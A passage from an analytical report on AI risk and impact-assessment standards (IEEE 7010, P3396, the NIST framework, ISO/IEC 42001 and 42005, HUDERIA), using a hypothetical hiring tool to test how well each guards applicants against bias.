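The surveys also create a privacy problem, because answers about anxiety are sensitive and applicants may fear that the employer will use them in its decision. IEEE 7010 refers users to data protection laws such as the GDPR but is not a data protection standard. It would be sensible to have an outside researcher hold the answers and not share them with the recruiters.

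When Schiff and colleagues wrote in 2020, there were no case studies of IEEE 7010 in use. They recommended an Industry Connections group to help people apply it, and the IEEE now has one. The IEEE Standards Association's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* lists implementation guides, workshops and teaching materials among the group's possible outputs. The IEEE Standards Association's *PARs Under Development* includes P7010.1, a recommended practice on using IEEE 7010 to pursue companies' environmental and social goals. According to the IEEE Standards Association, its drafters plan to identify well-known indicators but not to set metrics for measurement or reporting.

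### Design, buying and certification

IEEE 7010 helps an organisation measure a system's effects on people. IEEE 7000-2021 applies earlier, while engineers are still deciding what to build. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) describes it as a set of procedures that companies of any size can use to include ethical values when they explore and develop a concept. Engineers find out which values matter to the people affected, rank those values and turn them into design requirements. For example, job applicants might say they want a fair hearing. The vendor could turn this into a requirement that the tool send recruiters a random sample of low-ranked applications to read in full.

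IEEE 7000 and IEEE 3119-2025 are both full standards. IEEE 3119-2025 covers the procurement of AI and automated decision systems and is meant mainly for public bodies. Its steps run from defining the problem, through evaluating the vendor and the product, to negotiating and monitoring the contract. This could help a small town that lacks the staff to write its own questions for vendors, though it gives the town no extra power to make a vendor answer them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of whether vendors' reports about their own products help public bodies vet AI, cites IEEE 3119.

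The IEEE Standards Association's *Explore our AIS Communities* describes a programme, begun in 2018, to create a badge or mark for AI products, services and systems. The resulting certificate, which the IEEE later named CertifAIEd, has criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. People could train as authorised assessors by 2023, according to the references in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024).

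The plan was to award the badge based on the processes an organisation had followed. Such a badge can show that the hiring tool's vendor tests for bias and keeps good records, but not that women get a fair share of interviews at a particular employer, since that also depends on the cut-off and the recruiters. An employer that buys a certified tool still has to check its own figures.

### P3396 and the risks of AI outputs

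The IEEE authorized work on P3396, its broadest document on AI risk, on 21 September 2023. P3396 is to be a recommended practice for defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility over a system's whole life cycle. The text isn't public, but five people from the IEEE committee responsible for it, including the chair of the working group, described the ideas behind it in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (Tong, Cortês et al., 2025). They note that the paper represents their own views, not an IEEE consensus, so the final text may differ.

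They define risk much as product safety specialists do, and separate two sources of it. Process risk comes from how people build or run a system, for instance by training it on biased data or testing it too little. Outcome risk comes from what the system produces and how that affects the world. In the hiring case, training the tool on past decisions by biased recruiters creates a process risk, and the lost interviews are the outcome.

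Tong and colleagues want assessors of generative AI to give priority to outcomes, arguing that a flaw in development matters mainly because of what it may lead to. A perfectly transparent model can still produce harmful content, they note, and a carelessly built one may do little damage if its outputs are harmless.

This claim about what ultimately matters is hard to dispute, but it gives assessors limited guidance on what to check, because real outcomes appear only after the system is in use. Before launch, the hiring vendor can examine its training data and run tests, but it can't count the interviews that applicants at a new customer will lose. If assessors neglected process risks, some people would be harmed before anyone had evidence of a problem. Tong and colleagues partly account for this by listing the process failures that make each kind of harm more likely.

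Their main proposal is to sort the outputs of AI into four classes according to the kind of information in them. The hiring examples in this table are illustrations:

| Class of output | Example in hiring | Main harms | What to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-level: images, sound or video that people may take for real | A synthetic video of an applicant | Deception, damage to reputation | Authenticity and consent |
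| Knowledge-level: factual content | A summary of an applicant's career | False beliefs and bad decisions based on them | Accuracy |
| Decision or action plan: advice, decisions, instructions | A ranking of applicants | Unsafe or unfair treatment | Safety and fairness |
| Control tokens: passwords, keys and commands | A command that deletes an application | Security breaches, unauthorised actions | Security and privacy |

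One output can belong to several classes. If a chatbot summarises an applicant's career and advises the recruiter to reject them, the assessor has to check whether the summary is accurate and whether the advice is fair.

Tong and colleagues present this as an improvement on the EU's AI Act, which classes many systems as high-risk by area of use, such as education or employment. They cite critics who find such categories both too broad and too narrow. For example, a general chatbot can give dangerous medical advice even though nobody built it for medicine.

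However, the class of an output doesn't show how much is at stake. A film recommendation and a job rejection are both decision-level outputs, and only their settings show that the rejection matters much more. Tong and colleagues themselves rely on setting when they call for human oversight of decisions in "high-stakes domains (medicine, finance, hiring)". The four classes are therefore more useful as an addition to the AI Act's categories than as a replacement, because an assessor can use the setting to judge how serious a mistake would be and the class to decide what kind of mistake to look for.

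They also divide responsibility among developers, deployers, users and regulators, and the division varies with the class. For decisions such as ranking applicants, the developer should reduce bias in the training data and build in limits. The deployer, who often has the main responsibility for the outcome, should test the tool in its actual setting and arrange human review. Users should treat the ranking as advice and check important decisions with other people. Regulators can require that applicants be told about the tool's role and have a way to appeal.

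The purpose is to prevent a "responsibility gap", in which everyone involved blames somebody else. Tong and colleagues treat AI systems as tools, so that a person or an organisation is always responsible for the result. For example, if someone maliciously makes a harmful deepfake, that person is directly to blame. The platform shares the blame if it lacked reasonable safeguards, and so does the developer if it knowingly released a model prone to such misuse.

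But the roles aren't defined clearly enough to close the gap in the hiring case. Tong and colleagues define deployers as those who build AI into a product and offer it to users. By that definition, the vendor is the deployer, and the employer is probably a user with much lighter duties. Yet in their medical example, the hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is the deployer and must make sure the tool has passed clinical validation. By analogy, the employer would be the deployer and have to test the ranking on its own applicants. Under the AI Act's definition, the employer is clearly the deployer. If P3396 doesn't settle this, the vendor and the employer could each assume the other is responsible for testing.

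Applicants don't fit any of the four roles either, although they bear most of the harm. Tong and colleagues do want people subject to AI decisions to have information and a way to object. Their framework sets no limits on acceptable risk, so an assessor could use it to identify unfair rejections as the main danger but not to determine how many would be too many.

The project has moved slowly. AI Standards Hub's *IEEE P3396* still listed it as "pre-draft" in June 2025, nearly two years after the PAR. The IEEE Standards Association lists it as active, but it had shown no public sign of a ballot or published text by late 2026. The PAR's usual four-year term ends in late 2027, although the working group could request an extension.

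### "Should" or "shall"

People usually defend recommended practices on the grounds that AI changes quickly and experts may agree on advice sooner than on requirements. They also argue that users need room for judgement in adapting the advice to very different systems.

The IEEE's own record gives little support to the claim about speed. Work on IEEE 7010 had been going on for at least two years when the standard was published on 1 May 2020, although its PAR is dated less than six months earlier, on 7 November 2019. Members of its working group described the project in a 2018 report, under the title "Well-being Metrics Standard".

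P2863, a recommended practice on how organisations should govern their use of AI, took longer. The IEEE Standards Association's *22 Oct 2025 NesCom recommendations v1* (2025) lists it among the projects seeking more time, which suggests that it had used up its four years. An approved draft was on sale in 2026 for $102, according to mystandards.biz's *IEEE P2863* (2026). IEEE 7000, a full standard, took about five years. These documents are too few to show whether recommended practices take less time than full standards, but the difference is probably small because both go through the same drafting and balloting.

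The case for judgement is better, because a firm requirement can do harm when experts don't yet know the right number or when no single number suits every case. Suppose an IEEE standard required the women's interview rate to be at least 0.8 times the men's, a rule of thumb that US regulators have used since 1978 to look for discrimination in hiring. The employer's ratio is 0.77, so it fails. It would pass by giving women 348 of its 1,000 interviews instead of 340, although equal rates would require 400. If the remaining gap came from a faulty scoring rule, the employer could keep the rule and cite the standard.

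The obvious objection is that recommendations worded with "should" aren't binding. An employer could interview two recruiters and no applicants, choose only the indicators that make the tool look good, skip the baseline and then tell the public that it had used IEEE 7010. It would have ignored much of the advice without breaking any requirement. The applicants, who have the most to gain from a proper assessment, would have no way to insist on one.

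Defenders can reply that others may require compliance, for instance a city that makes IEEE 7010 a condition of buying the tool. Schiff and colleagues point out that following a voluntary standard can help a company show good faith and reduce its liability, and that governments sometimes consider compliance when awarding contracts and grants. They also suggest that governments adopt a similar process for their own AI projects.

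This reply works for public bodies and large customers, who can write such conditions. It works less well for job applicants, who have no contract with the vendor and rarely know enough to sue the employer. A buyer could partly make up for this by requiring the vendor or employer to publish its assessment and explain every recommendation it didn't follow. Readers could then see whether the employer had spoken to any applicants and, if not, ask why.

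A standard can also take a middle course by requiring the steps and leaving the judgements open. Without knowing the right interview ratio, an auditor can still check whether an employer collected baseline data, spoke to rejected applicants and wrote down its reasons for keeping the tool. IEEE 7000 shows that IEEE members can agree on requirements for a process even in a field as disputed as ethics. Little was known about AI's effects in 2020, which was a good reason not to set limits in IEEE 7010 but a much weaker reason to make the baseline optional. The IEEE could also have issued the steps as requirements in a trial-use standard and revised them after a few years of experience.

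According to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 8000 Working Group*, the group is drafting a full standard, P8000.1, with a method and criteria for scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems. The scores are to cover both technical properties, such as robustness, and social and ethical ones, and the drafters also want them to reflect how these properties affect each other. The working group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026. Like the Canadian officials who wrote the questionnaire for government systems, the drafters will have to decide how many points each property is worth and whether a high score for security can make up for a low one for fairness.

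## General risk frameworks from NIST and ISO, 2021 to 2026

While IEEE members were writing recommended practices, the US Congress directed NIST, a government agency, to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks with companies and other organisations. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, gave NIST two years to do this. Congress also wanted the framework to align with international standards where appropriate. ISO and IEC were drafting their own guidance on AI risk at the time.

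### Drafting in public

NIST began work on its AI risk framework in July 2021 with a request for information on 12 topics, including the greatest difficulties in managing AI risk and the best structure for the framework. It published a concept paper that December and drafts in March and August 2022, and also held three workshops. It published the final text on 26 January 2023, just over three weeks after Congress's deadline.

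In September 2021, in the first of two IEEE contributions, the IEEE Standards Association asked NIST to consider AI from the perspective of "societal impact assessment". It argued that people who judge a system only by economic growth notice different risks from people who also consider well-being and the environment. It also wanted a simple basic format for telling users and affected people about risks, and clear legal responsibility throughout a system's life. One of its examples was a facial recognition system that uses a transparent algorithm and accurately identifies people of every race. Such a system would pass a bias test but could still give a small minority vast control over everyone else.

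By April 2022 there was a draft to criticise. IEEE-USA's *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) combines comments from IEEE-USA, which represents about 150,000 American members, with comments from the IEEE Standards Association. Both supported the project, but the Standards Association found the draft too general and short of ways to measure risk. Some of their requests fared better than others:

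| Request in April 2022 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Tiers, with stricter risk management for systems that have more impact | No tiers |
| A record of how organisations weigh risks | Many items call for documentation |
| Advice on whether to deploy a system, perhaps with red lines | An item on making this decision, and general advice to stop if the risk is unacceptable |
| Separate treatment of people subject to AI decisions, whom the draft grouped with the general public | A separate entry for affected individuals and communities |
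| Attention to the environment | An item on environmental impact |
| Attention to the retirement of systems | An item on decommissioning |
| Ways for harmed people to seek redress | Items on reporting problems and appealing outcomes |

Other organisations may have made the same requests, so the matches don't prove that the IEEE caused the changes. The most important gap is the lack of tiers. IEEE-USA wanted the strictest risk management for systems that affect people's lives, well-being or liberty. It cited IEEE 1012, a standard under which more critical systems get more intensive checks, some by independent reviewers. NIST instead let each organisation decide how much scrutiny to apply.

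NIST's process was easier for outsiders than ISO's in one respect, because a charity could write to NIST directly without first persuading a national standards body. NIST's programme page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the process as "consensus-driven", but nobody outside NIST voted on the result. Under IEEE balloting rules, an unresolved objection about tiers would have gone back to the voters, whereas NIST could decide against the idea on its own. As a government agency, NIST also takes orders from the government of the day, which became important in 2025.

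### Federal officials in private standards work

US government agencies should use voluntary consensus standards, which private bodies write, instead of creating their own, unless using them would be illegal or impractical. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, signed in March 1996, established this preference, and Circular A-119 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to apply it. A body that writes such standards has to be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, offer a way to appeal and decide by consensus.

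The circular, as revised in 2016, also encourages officials to join the committees that write standards. They can take part in technical debates, vote where the body's rules allow it, and serve as chairs if the members choose them. They should participate on equal terms with other members and avoid even the appearance of undue influence. An agency doesn't endorse a standard just because one of its employees helped write it.

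A NIST scientist can help draft an SC 42 document as one of the US experts, but the American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, represents the United States in ISO. This gives officials a say in documents that companies use in many countries, though an official who wants a stricter limit to protect the public can lose the argument to the firms whose products the limit would restrict. When NIST writes the text itself, companies can object but can't block it.

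### Version 1.0 of the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) has two parts. The first covers how to think about risk and what makes an AI system trustworthy. NIST wants a system to be:

- valid and reliable, so that it does its job correctly and consistently
- safe for people, property and the environment
- protected against attacks and able to recover from failures
- open to scrutiny, with someone accountable for it
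- explainable, so that people can understand how it works and what its results mean
- careful with personal information
- fair, with harmful bias kept under control

In the hiring case, the ranking tool is valid if the applicants it places near the top tend to be better at the job. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other qualities, which makes sense because good security doesn't help much if the tool picks the wrong people. Some of these qualities can conflict. For example, the employer needs to know applicants' sex to test for sex bias, but collecting it reduces their privacy. NIST expects organisations to settle such conflicts according to the setting and doesn't provide a formula.

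The second part, called the Core, has four functions. NIST divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing a result the organisation should achieve.

| Function | What the organisation does | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | One manager answers for the tool and can stop its use |
| Map | Studies the setting and identifies possible impacts | Staff record who applies, the cut-off and how recruiters use the ranking |
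| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | An analyst compares interview rates for men and women |
| Manage | Decides which risks to deal with, and acts | The employer asks the vendor to correct the scoring rule |

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other functions can apply to a single system. Staff may move back and forth between the functions. For instance, if an analyst finds an unexpected gap, the employer may have to return to Map and ask who else the tool affects.

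Three subcategories show how the functions connect. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances. Under MEASURE 2.11, it evaluates fairness and bias and records the results. Under MANAGE 1.1, it decides whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed".

Two employers can do what NIST recommends in all three subcategories and still make different decisions about the same tool. Suppose the first decides in advance that the women's interview rate must be at least 0.9 times the men's. It measures a ratio of 0.77 and stops using the tool until the vendor fixes it. The second, with the same mix of applicants, sets its limit at 0.7 and keeps using the tool. Out of 1,000 interviews, the first employer's limit guarantees women at least 375, and the second's only 319.

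NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing or using a system that presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already occurring. This advice would cover a medical device that is injuring patients. It gives the second employer little guidance, because people disagree about whether 60 lost interviews count as severe harm.

### Profiles

Few organisations need all 72 subcategories equally, so an organisation can use a profile to adapt the framework to a particular use, industry or technology. It can also write one profile of its current practice and another of the practice it wants. The employer might record in its current profile that nobody compares interview rates, and in its target profile that an analyst compares them every three months. Managers can then compare the two profiles to decide what to work on.

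NIST published its best-known profile, on generative AI, on 26 July 2024. It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including false claims stated confidently, leaks of personal data, help with chemical or biological weapons, and problems caused by other firms' components. NIST suggests more than 200 actions to address these risks and links them to the framework's subcategories.

If the employer added a chatbot to summarise applications, for example, the chatbot might invent a two-year break in someone's career. An employer following the profile would check a sample of summaries against the original applications before launch and continue to do so afterwards. It would still have to decide how many such errors to accept.

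NIST has continued to write profiles. In April 2026 it released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. According to the National Law Review, NIST also scheduled a workshop for 14 January 2026 on a preliminary draft about AI and cybersecurity, which builds on the AI framework and NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework.

### ISO 31000 and its adaptation to AI

ISO took a different route, starting from a general standard that many companies already used. ISO 31000, first published in 2009 and revised in 2018, applies to any kind of risk, from floods to currency movements. An organisation follows these steps:

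1. It defines the scope of the work, studies its circumstances and sets criteria for judging risks.
2. It identifies what could help or hinder its objectives.
3. It analyses each risk, including the causes, the likelihood and the consequences.
4. It compares the results with its criteria.
5. It chooses how to treat the risks that need treatment, and checks whether the treatment worked.

Throughout, the organisation consults interested people, keeps records and watches for changes.

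Because ISO 31000 defines risk by the organisation's objectives, an organisation can treat a risk without reducing the harm to other people. It can drop the activity, remove the source of the risk, or make the event less likely or less damaging, but it can also share the risk through contracts or insurance, or knowingly accept it. An employer that insures itself against discrimination claims has treated one of its risks, even though the women's shortfall stays the same. The product safety methods in Guide 51 don't allow this, because each remedy must reduce the danger to people.

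ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It keeps its principles and process and adds advice where AI raises new problems. One annex covers objectives an organisation might have for AI, such as fairness, safety and privacy. A second covers common sources of risk, such as flawed training data or a high level of automation. A third relates risk management to the stages of a system's life, which is useful when a vendor retrains a model after the sale.

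ISO/IEC 23894 brings the two meanings of risk closer together by listing fairness as a possible objective. It also recommends that users consider consequences for individuals and societies. But it contains only guidance, and the employer still chooses its own objectives. No one can be certified against ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard with requirements that an auditor can check. To conform, an organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, train people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It must also carry out AI risk assessments and AI system impact assessments.

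In the risk assessment, the organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, then identifies and analyses its risks and compares them with those criteria. It plans how to treat the risks that need treatment, compares the planned measures with a list of 38 controls in an annex, and explains which controls it has included or left out.

The organisation must also carry out an impact assessment, document the results and consider them in the risk assessment. It must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed.

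The employer's risk assessment might include lawsuits, the vendor's possible bankruptcy and poor hiring decisions. Its impact assessment would include the effects on applicants who lose an interview, which the employer might never consider if it did only a risk assessment. The later ISO/IEC 42005 gives more detailed advice on impact assessments.

The ISO documents work best together. ISO 31000 provides the general process, ISO/IEC 23894 helps people apply it to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 makes risk and impact assessment part of how the organisation runs. A company can also meet ISO/IEC 42001 with another suitable method, and it can reuse much of what it already does under the NIST framework.

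Companies hire a certification body, usually a private firm, to audit them and issue the certificate, since ISO doesn't issue certificates itself. The auditors first review the company's documents, then interview staff and examine a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these auditors. AI developers have also sought certificates, including Anthropic, which announced in January 2025 that it had one.

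The certificate means that auditors judged the organisation's management system to meet the requirements for the activities listed in its scope, but it doesn't certify that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or safe. Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool sets a minimum of 0.7 for the ratio of women's to men's interview rates, measures 0.77 in a trial with one customer, records this and reviews it every year. An auditor might question the vendor's reasons for choosing 0.7, but the standard sets no minimum of its own.

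A certificate's scope can also mislead buyers. A vendor might get a certificate that covers its customer service chatbot and display it on the sales page for the ranking tool. A careful buyer would read the scope, then ask for the vendor's risk criteria and the impact assessment for the tool itself. The certificate also doesn't show compliance with the EU's AI Act, since the European Commission has found that ISO/IEC 42001 falls short of what the law requires.

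I still wouldn't dismiss the certificate. A vendor with no process might not know that its customer's ratio was 0.77, and an outside auditor is more likely to notice that than the vendor's sales staff.

### Matching one framework to another

A company that uses the NIST framework can reuse some of that work when it seeks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. NIST has published tables, called crosswalks, that match items in its framework with passages in ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. It has also worked with the governments of Singapore and Japan to match the framework with their guidance.

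Such tables help people find related passages, but those passages may not be equally binding. For instance, NIST's item on risk tolerances covers much the same subject as the risk criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, and both let the company decide what the limit is. A company can ignore the NIST item without consequences, but it can't get certified to ISO/IEC 42001 without setting the criteria.

The matches also depend on judgement. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, compared the 72 subcategories with a private set of controls for companies adopting AI and concluded that the controls met 47 directly and 25 in part. Saxton drafted the comparison with AI assistance and reviewed it the following day, expressing high confidence in 62 matches and medium confidence in the other 10. Another reviewer could easily classify some of the direct matches as partial, or the reverse.

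The crosswalks achieve some of the aims of the 2020 IEEE initiative. A vendor selling the ranking tool to a bank, a hospital and a ministry could write one report on bias testing and show each customer which of its preferred items the report addresses. The crosswalks fall short of a common framework because the customers may still use different measures and limits. A ratio of 0.77 could be acceptable to the bank and unacceptable to the ministry, and a crosswalk would not show which of them was too lenient.

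### Revision in Washington and in SC 42

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. This probably applied most clearly to a category under Govern about diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce. The effect on bias testing was less clear, because the framework covers fairness and harmful bias in separate items, and the White House didn't list those topics.

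In late September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the preferred federal term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the federal term covers even a simple tool that ranks job applications. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

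On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. The draft keeps version 1.0's four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The public can again send comments directly to NIST, but the White House had settled some of the content before NIST asked for them.

NIST has also been working on how to respond to AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. They discussed attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. Future work may include updating NIST's advice on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. Clearer responsibilities would help the hiring vendor and the employer, who could otherwise each wait for the other to investigate a complaint.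 NIST has separate projects on AI agents.

SC 42 has been amending ISO/IEC 22989, its standard on AI terms, to cover generative AI. This also matters to users of the NIST framework, because NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from that standard. If NIST keeps the new federal vocabulary and SC 42 keeps "AI", anyone writing a future crosswalk will have to match the terms as well as the clauses. ISO and IEC normally review a standard within five years, so ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 are due for review by 2028.

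### Should a general framework set limits?

IEEE-USA identified the main weakness of the NIST framework in 2022, when it wrote that each organisation would make a "subjective calculus" about which risks deserved attention and which it could neglect. The final version encourages organisations to document that reasoning, but the employer that saves money with the ranking tool still sets the limit on acceptable risk and assesses its own results. In an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, an outsider checks the process, but the employer still sets that limit.

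*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for regulating the most advanced models, contains a similar complaint about AI developers. Under the proposal, NIST and other agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, much as US agencies do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards.

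Defenders of the general frameworks can reply that organisations use them because they are flexible. IEEE-USA itself wanted a flexible tool that could keep up with the technology. A limit on the ratio between interview rates would not apply to a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays, and a small firm might abandon a framework that required it to run the same tests as a large bank.

Flexible frameworks are also easy for lawmakers to refer to. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can have a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. This gives companies a reason to use the profile, but it also makes the profile's lack of risk limits more serious, because a company can gain legal protection while choosing for itself how much risk to accept.

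The case for flexibility is a good argument against setting one limit for every AI system, but it hardly justifies letting an organisation choose its limit after seeing the results or keep it secret. NIST could recommend that organisations set their limits before testing and publish them with the results. This would be similar to the IEEE Standards Association's 2022 suggestion that organisations publish risk ratings or impact assessments. Regulators could add limits in fields where they know enough to choose them. In hiring, US regulators already use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, so an employer that published a limit of 0.7 would at least have to explain why.

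## The international standard for impact assessment, 2025

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must assess how its AI systems affect people, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains little advice on how to do it. On 28 May 2025, ISO and IEC published that advice in ISO/IEC 42005, a 39-page document. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI can use it. Organisations cannot be certified against it because it contains guidance and no requirements, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

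ISO/IEC charge 181 Swiss francs for the full text. Anyone can read the scope and the first definitions for free, and a sample of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), runs through clause 5.6. After that, only the headings are public, and Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2025) lists them in the most detail. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, outlines the rest. CMS calls the provisions in these later clauses "requirements", but they too are recommendations.

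ISO/IEC's formal definition of an impact assessment requires an organisation to consider the impacts and document the process, but not to act on what it finds.

### Setting up the process

Clause 5 covers the impact assessment process, which an organisation designs once and then applies to each of its AI systems. The organisation should document the process, keep the document up to date and, where appropriate, show it to interested parties. These are people or organisations that can influence a decision, are affected by it, or believe they are. The organisation should also record how the impact assessment fits with its other work, such as its general risk assessment.

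ISO/IEC accept that the assessment process will vary and list the factors that can shape it. Some are obvious, such as the system's intended use, the law and local values. The list also includes the organisation's risk appetite and the competition in its market, which are odd considerations when assessing harm to other people. An employer with a large appetite for risk could use these two factors to justify a cursory assessment of its hiring tool.

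The organisation also decides when to assess. It may limit full assessments to "high-risk" systems, but it should then document what it means by high-risk, and it can use a short version of the assessment to sort its systems. Later, it should consider a new assessment if any of these change:

- the system's intended use or its users
- the data, the type or complexity of the system, or its performance
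- customers' expectations
- the setting in which the system operates
- the law, contracts, internal policies, the interested parties, or the places and sectors in which the organisation works

Unlike the triggers in Canada's directive, this list clearly covers a vendor retraining its model on new data. ISO/IEC advise organisations to finish the new assessment before making the change, though organisations need only "consider" doing one.

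Changes outside the software can also alter a system's impact. If the employer cut its interviews from 1,000 to 500 and the scores kept the same pattern, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates would fall from 0.77 to about 0.73. An employer that watches only for software updates would miss this. If the change is unplanned, such as when a large local firm closes and thousands of its former staff apply, the employer can only reassess afterwards.

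Each assessment needs a scope, which can be a whole system or one component. In the hiring case, the vendor might assess the scoring model while the employer assesses the whole process from application to interview. The organisation should decide who sets the scope, finds the resources, talks to interested parties and reports the results. It should choose people with suitable experience and access to the necessary information.

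Clause 5.7 covers thresholds, but only its heading is public. Two definitions in the final draft help explain it. A *sensitive use* can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies. A *restricted use* is one that laws, company policies or contracts constrain. Ranking job applicants in the EU is probably both, since it affects people's livelihoods and the AI Act regulates it. According to CMS, organisations should base their thresholds on the law, interested parties' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and document what happens when a use is found to be sensitive, such as an additional review.

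The heading of clause 5.7 also includes "impact scales", which presumably grade how serious an impact is. The public text doesn't show whether ISO and IEC suggest a scale or leave each organisation to create its own, and CMS doesn't describe one.

In the remaining steps, the organisation carries out the assessment, analyses and reports the results, gets approval and keeps the assessment up to date. CMS explains that assessors should judge the size and likelihood of each impact. The approval procedure should specify who signs off and when someone outside the organisation must validate the work. An organisation could apparently decide that outside validation is never necessary and still claim to have followed the advice.

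### The written record, with the hiring tool as an example

Clause 6 covers the contents of the record. Suppose the employer fills in a record after using the ranking tool for a year. Its recruiters take six minutes to read an application, so they used to spend 1,000 hours reading all 10,000. Now they read only the 1,000 top-ranked applications, which takes 100 hours.

| Part of the record | The employer's entry | What the assessor must judge |
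|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find good candidates in less time | What counts as a good candidate |
| Intended use | Recruiters use the ranking as advice | How far down the list they should read |
| Unintended use | Using the scores to set starting salaries | Which other uses to consider |
| Data | Past applications and recruiters' decisions | Whether those decisions were fair |
| Model | The vendor's description, version number and test results | Whether the vendor has disclosed enough |
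| Deployment setting | One country, two languages, one interview for every ten applications | Whether to test each language separately |
| Interested parties | Applicants, recruiters, the vendor, the staff council | Which groups of applicants to compare |
| Benefits | 900 hours saved, quicker replies | Who benefits, and how much |
| Harms | Women's interview rate is 0.77 times men's, a shortfall of 60 interviews | How serious this is, and whether the tool caused it |
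| Failures and misuse | The tool misreads an unusual CV; recruiters ignore everyone below the cut-off | How likely each one is |
| Measures | The vendor changes the scoring rule on career breaks; recruiters read 500 low-ranked applications | Whether this is enough |

The ratio of 0.77 belongs under fairness and discrimination, one of eight headings for benefits and harms. The others are accountability, transparency, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability and environmental impact. Most of these are qualities of a system and closely resemble NIST's list of what makes AI trustworthy, but they work less well as a list of what can happen to people. A woman who loses an interview may lose income, confidence and months of her career, and none of these has its own heading. The twelve domains of well-being in IEEE 7010, which include work, health and the economy, would be more likely to bring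 these losses to mind, and an employer could use both lists.

The assessor also has to choose how to express the gap. Women's chances of an interview were 23% lower than men's. Women got 60 fewer interviews than they would have at equal rates, a shortfall equal to about 1.5% of the women who applied. All three figures come from the same counts, but a manager who sees only the last may well approve the tool without further questions. A fair record would include all three and state that the cause is uncertain.

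The measures need the same scrutiny. If recruiters read a random 500 of the 9,000 low-ranked applications, they would spend 50 hours and find about three of every 60 people the tool had wrongly rejected. This could be a good way to discover a faulty scoring rule, but it would do little for the people the rule had already harmed. An employer that recorded this review as its only measure would complete the section but still miss most of the wrongly rejected applicants.

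The published heading for impacts is "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts". The sample of the final draft also has an alternative, "Actual and potential impacts", which sounds broader. The published wording gives an employer some room to leave out a harm by saying that nobody could reasonably have expected it.

### The annexes on harms and on other assessments

Annex C is a taxonomy of harms and benefits, with a template for assessing a system one objective at a time. CMS lists accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability, security, privacy and environmental impact among the objectives. Under fairness, the employer could record the 60 lost interviews as a harm and the use of the same criteria for everyone as a benefit. Under transparency, it could record that applicants don't know about the ranking, and that stored scores make past decisions easier to check. A template like this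 makes it harder to forget a whole category. CMS does not mention any weights for comparing the entries, and the public text shows only the annex's title.

Annex D helps organisations that already do other assessments, such as those for privacy, human rights, security, the environment, finance or business. It has separate guides for coordination, alignment and mapping. CMS recommends finding where the assessments overlap, reviewing several together where possible, keeping the documents in one place and appointing a coordinator. An employer in the EU could copy much of its description of the data from its data protection impact assessment.

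It would be safer to share only the facts between the two documents and keep their ratings separate. A business impact assessment is mainly about what could go wrong for the company, so a week without the recruitment software may count as "high impact". If the employer ranked the impacts from both documents together, the 60 interviews could end up below the software failure.

techUK's *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, an article from a British technology trade body, contains a frank account of why companies may need this help. Impact assessments are hard to tie to a commercial need, and companies keen to make a profit often misunderstand and fear human rights. techUK also claims that assessing impacts in this way ensures safe outputs, which goes too far. An employer can document a gap thoroughly and leave it in place.

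### HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has its own method, HUDERIA. The methodology builds on a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, its Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and a first set of supporting lists in February 2026.

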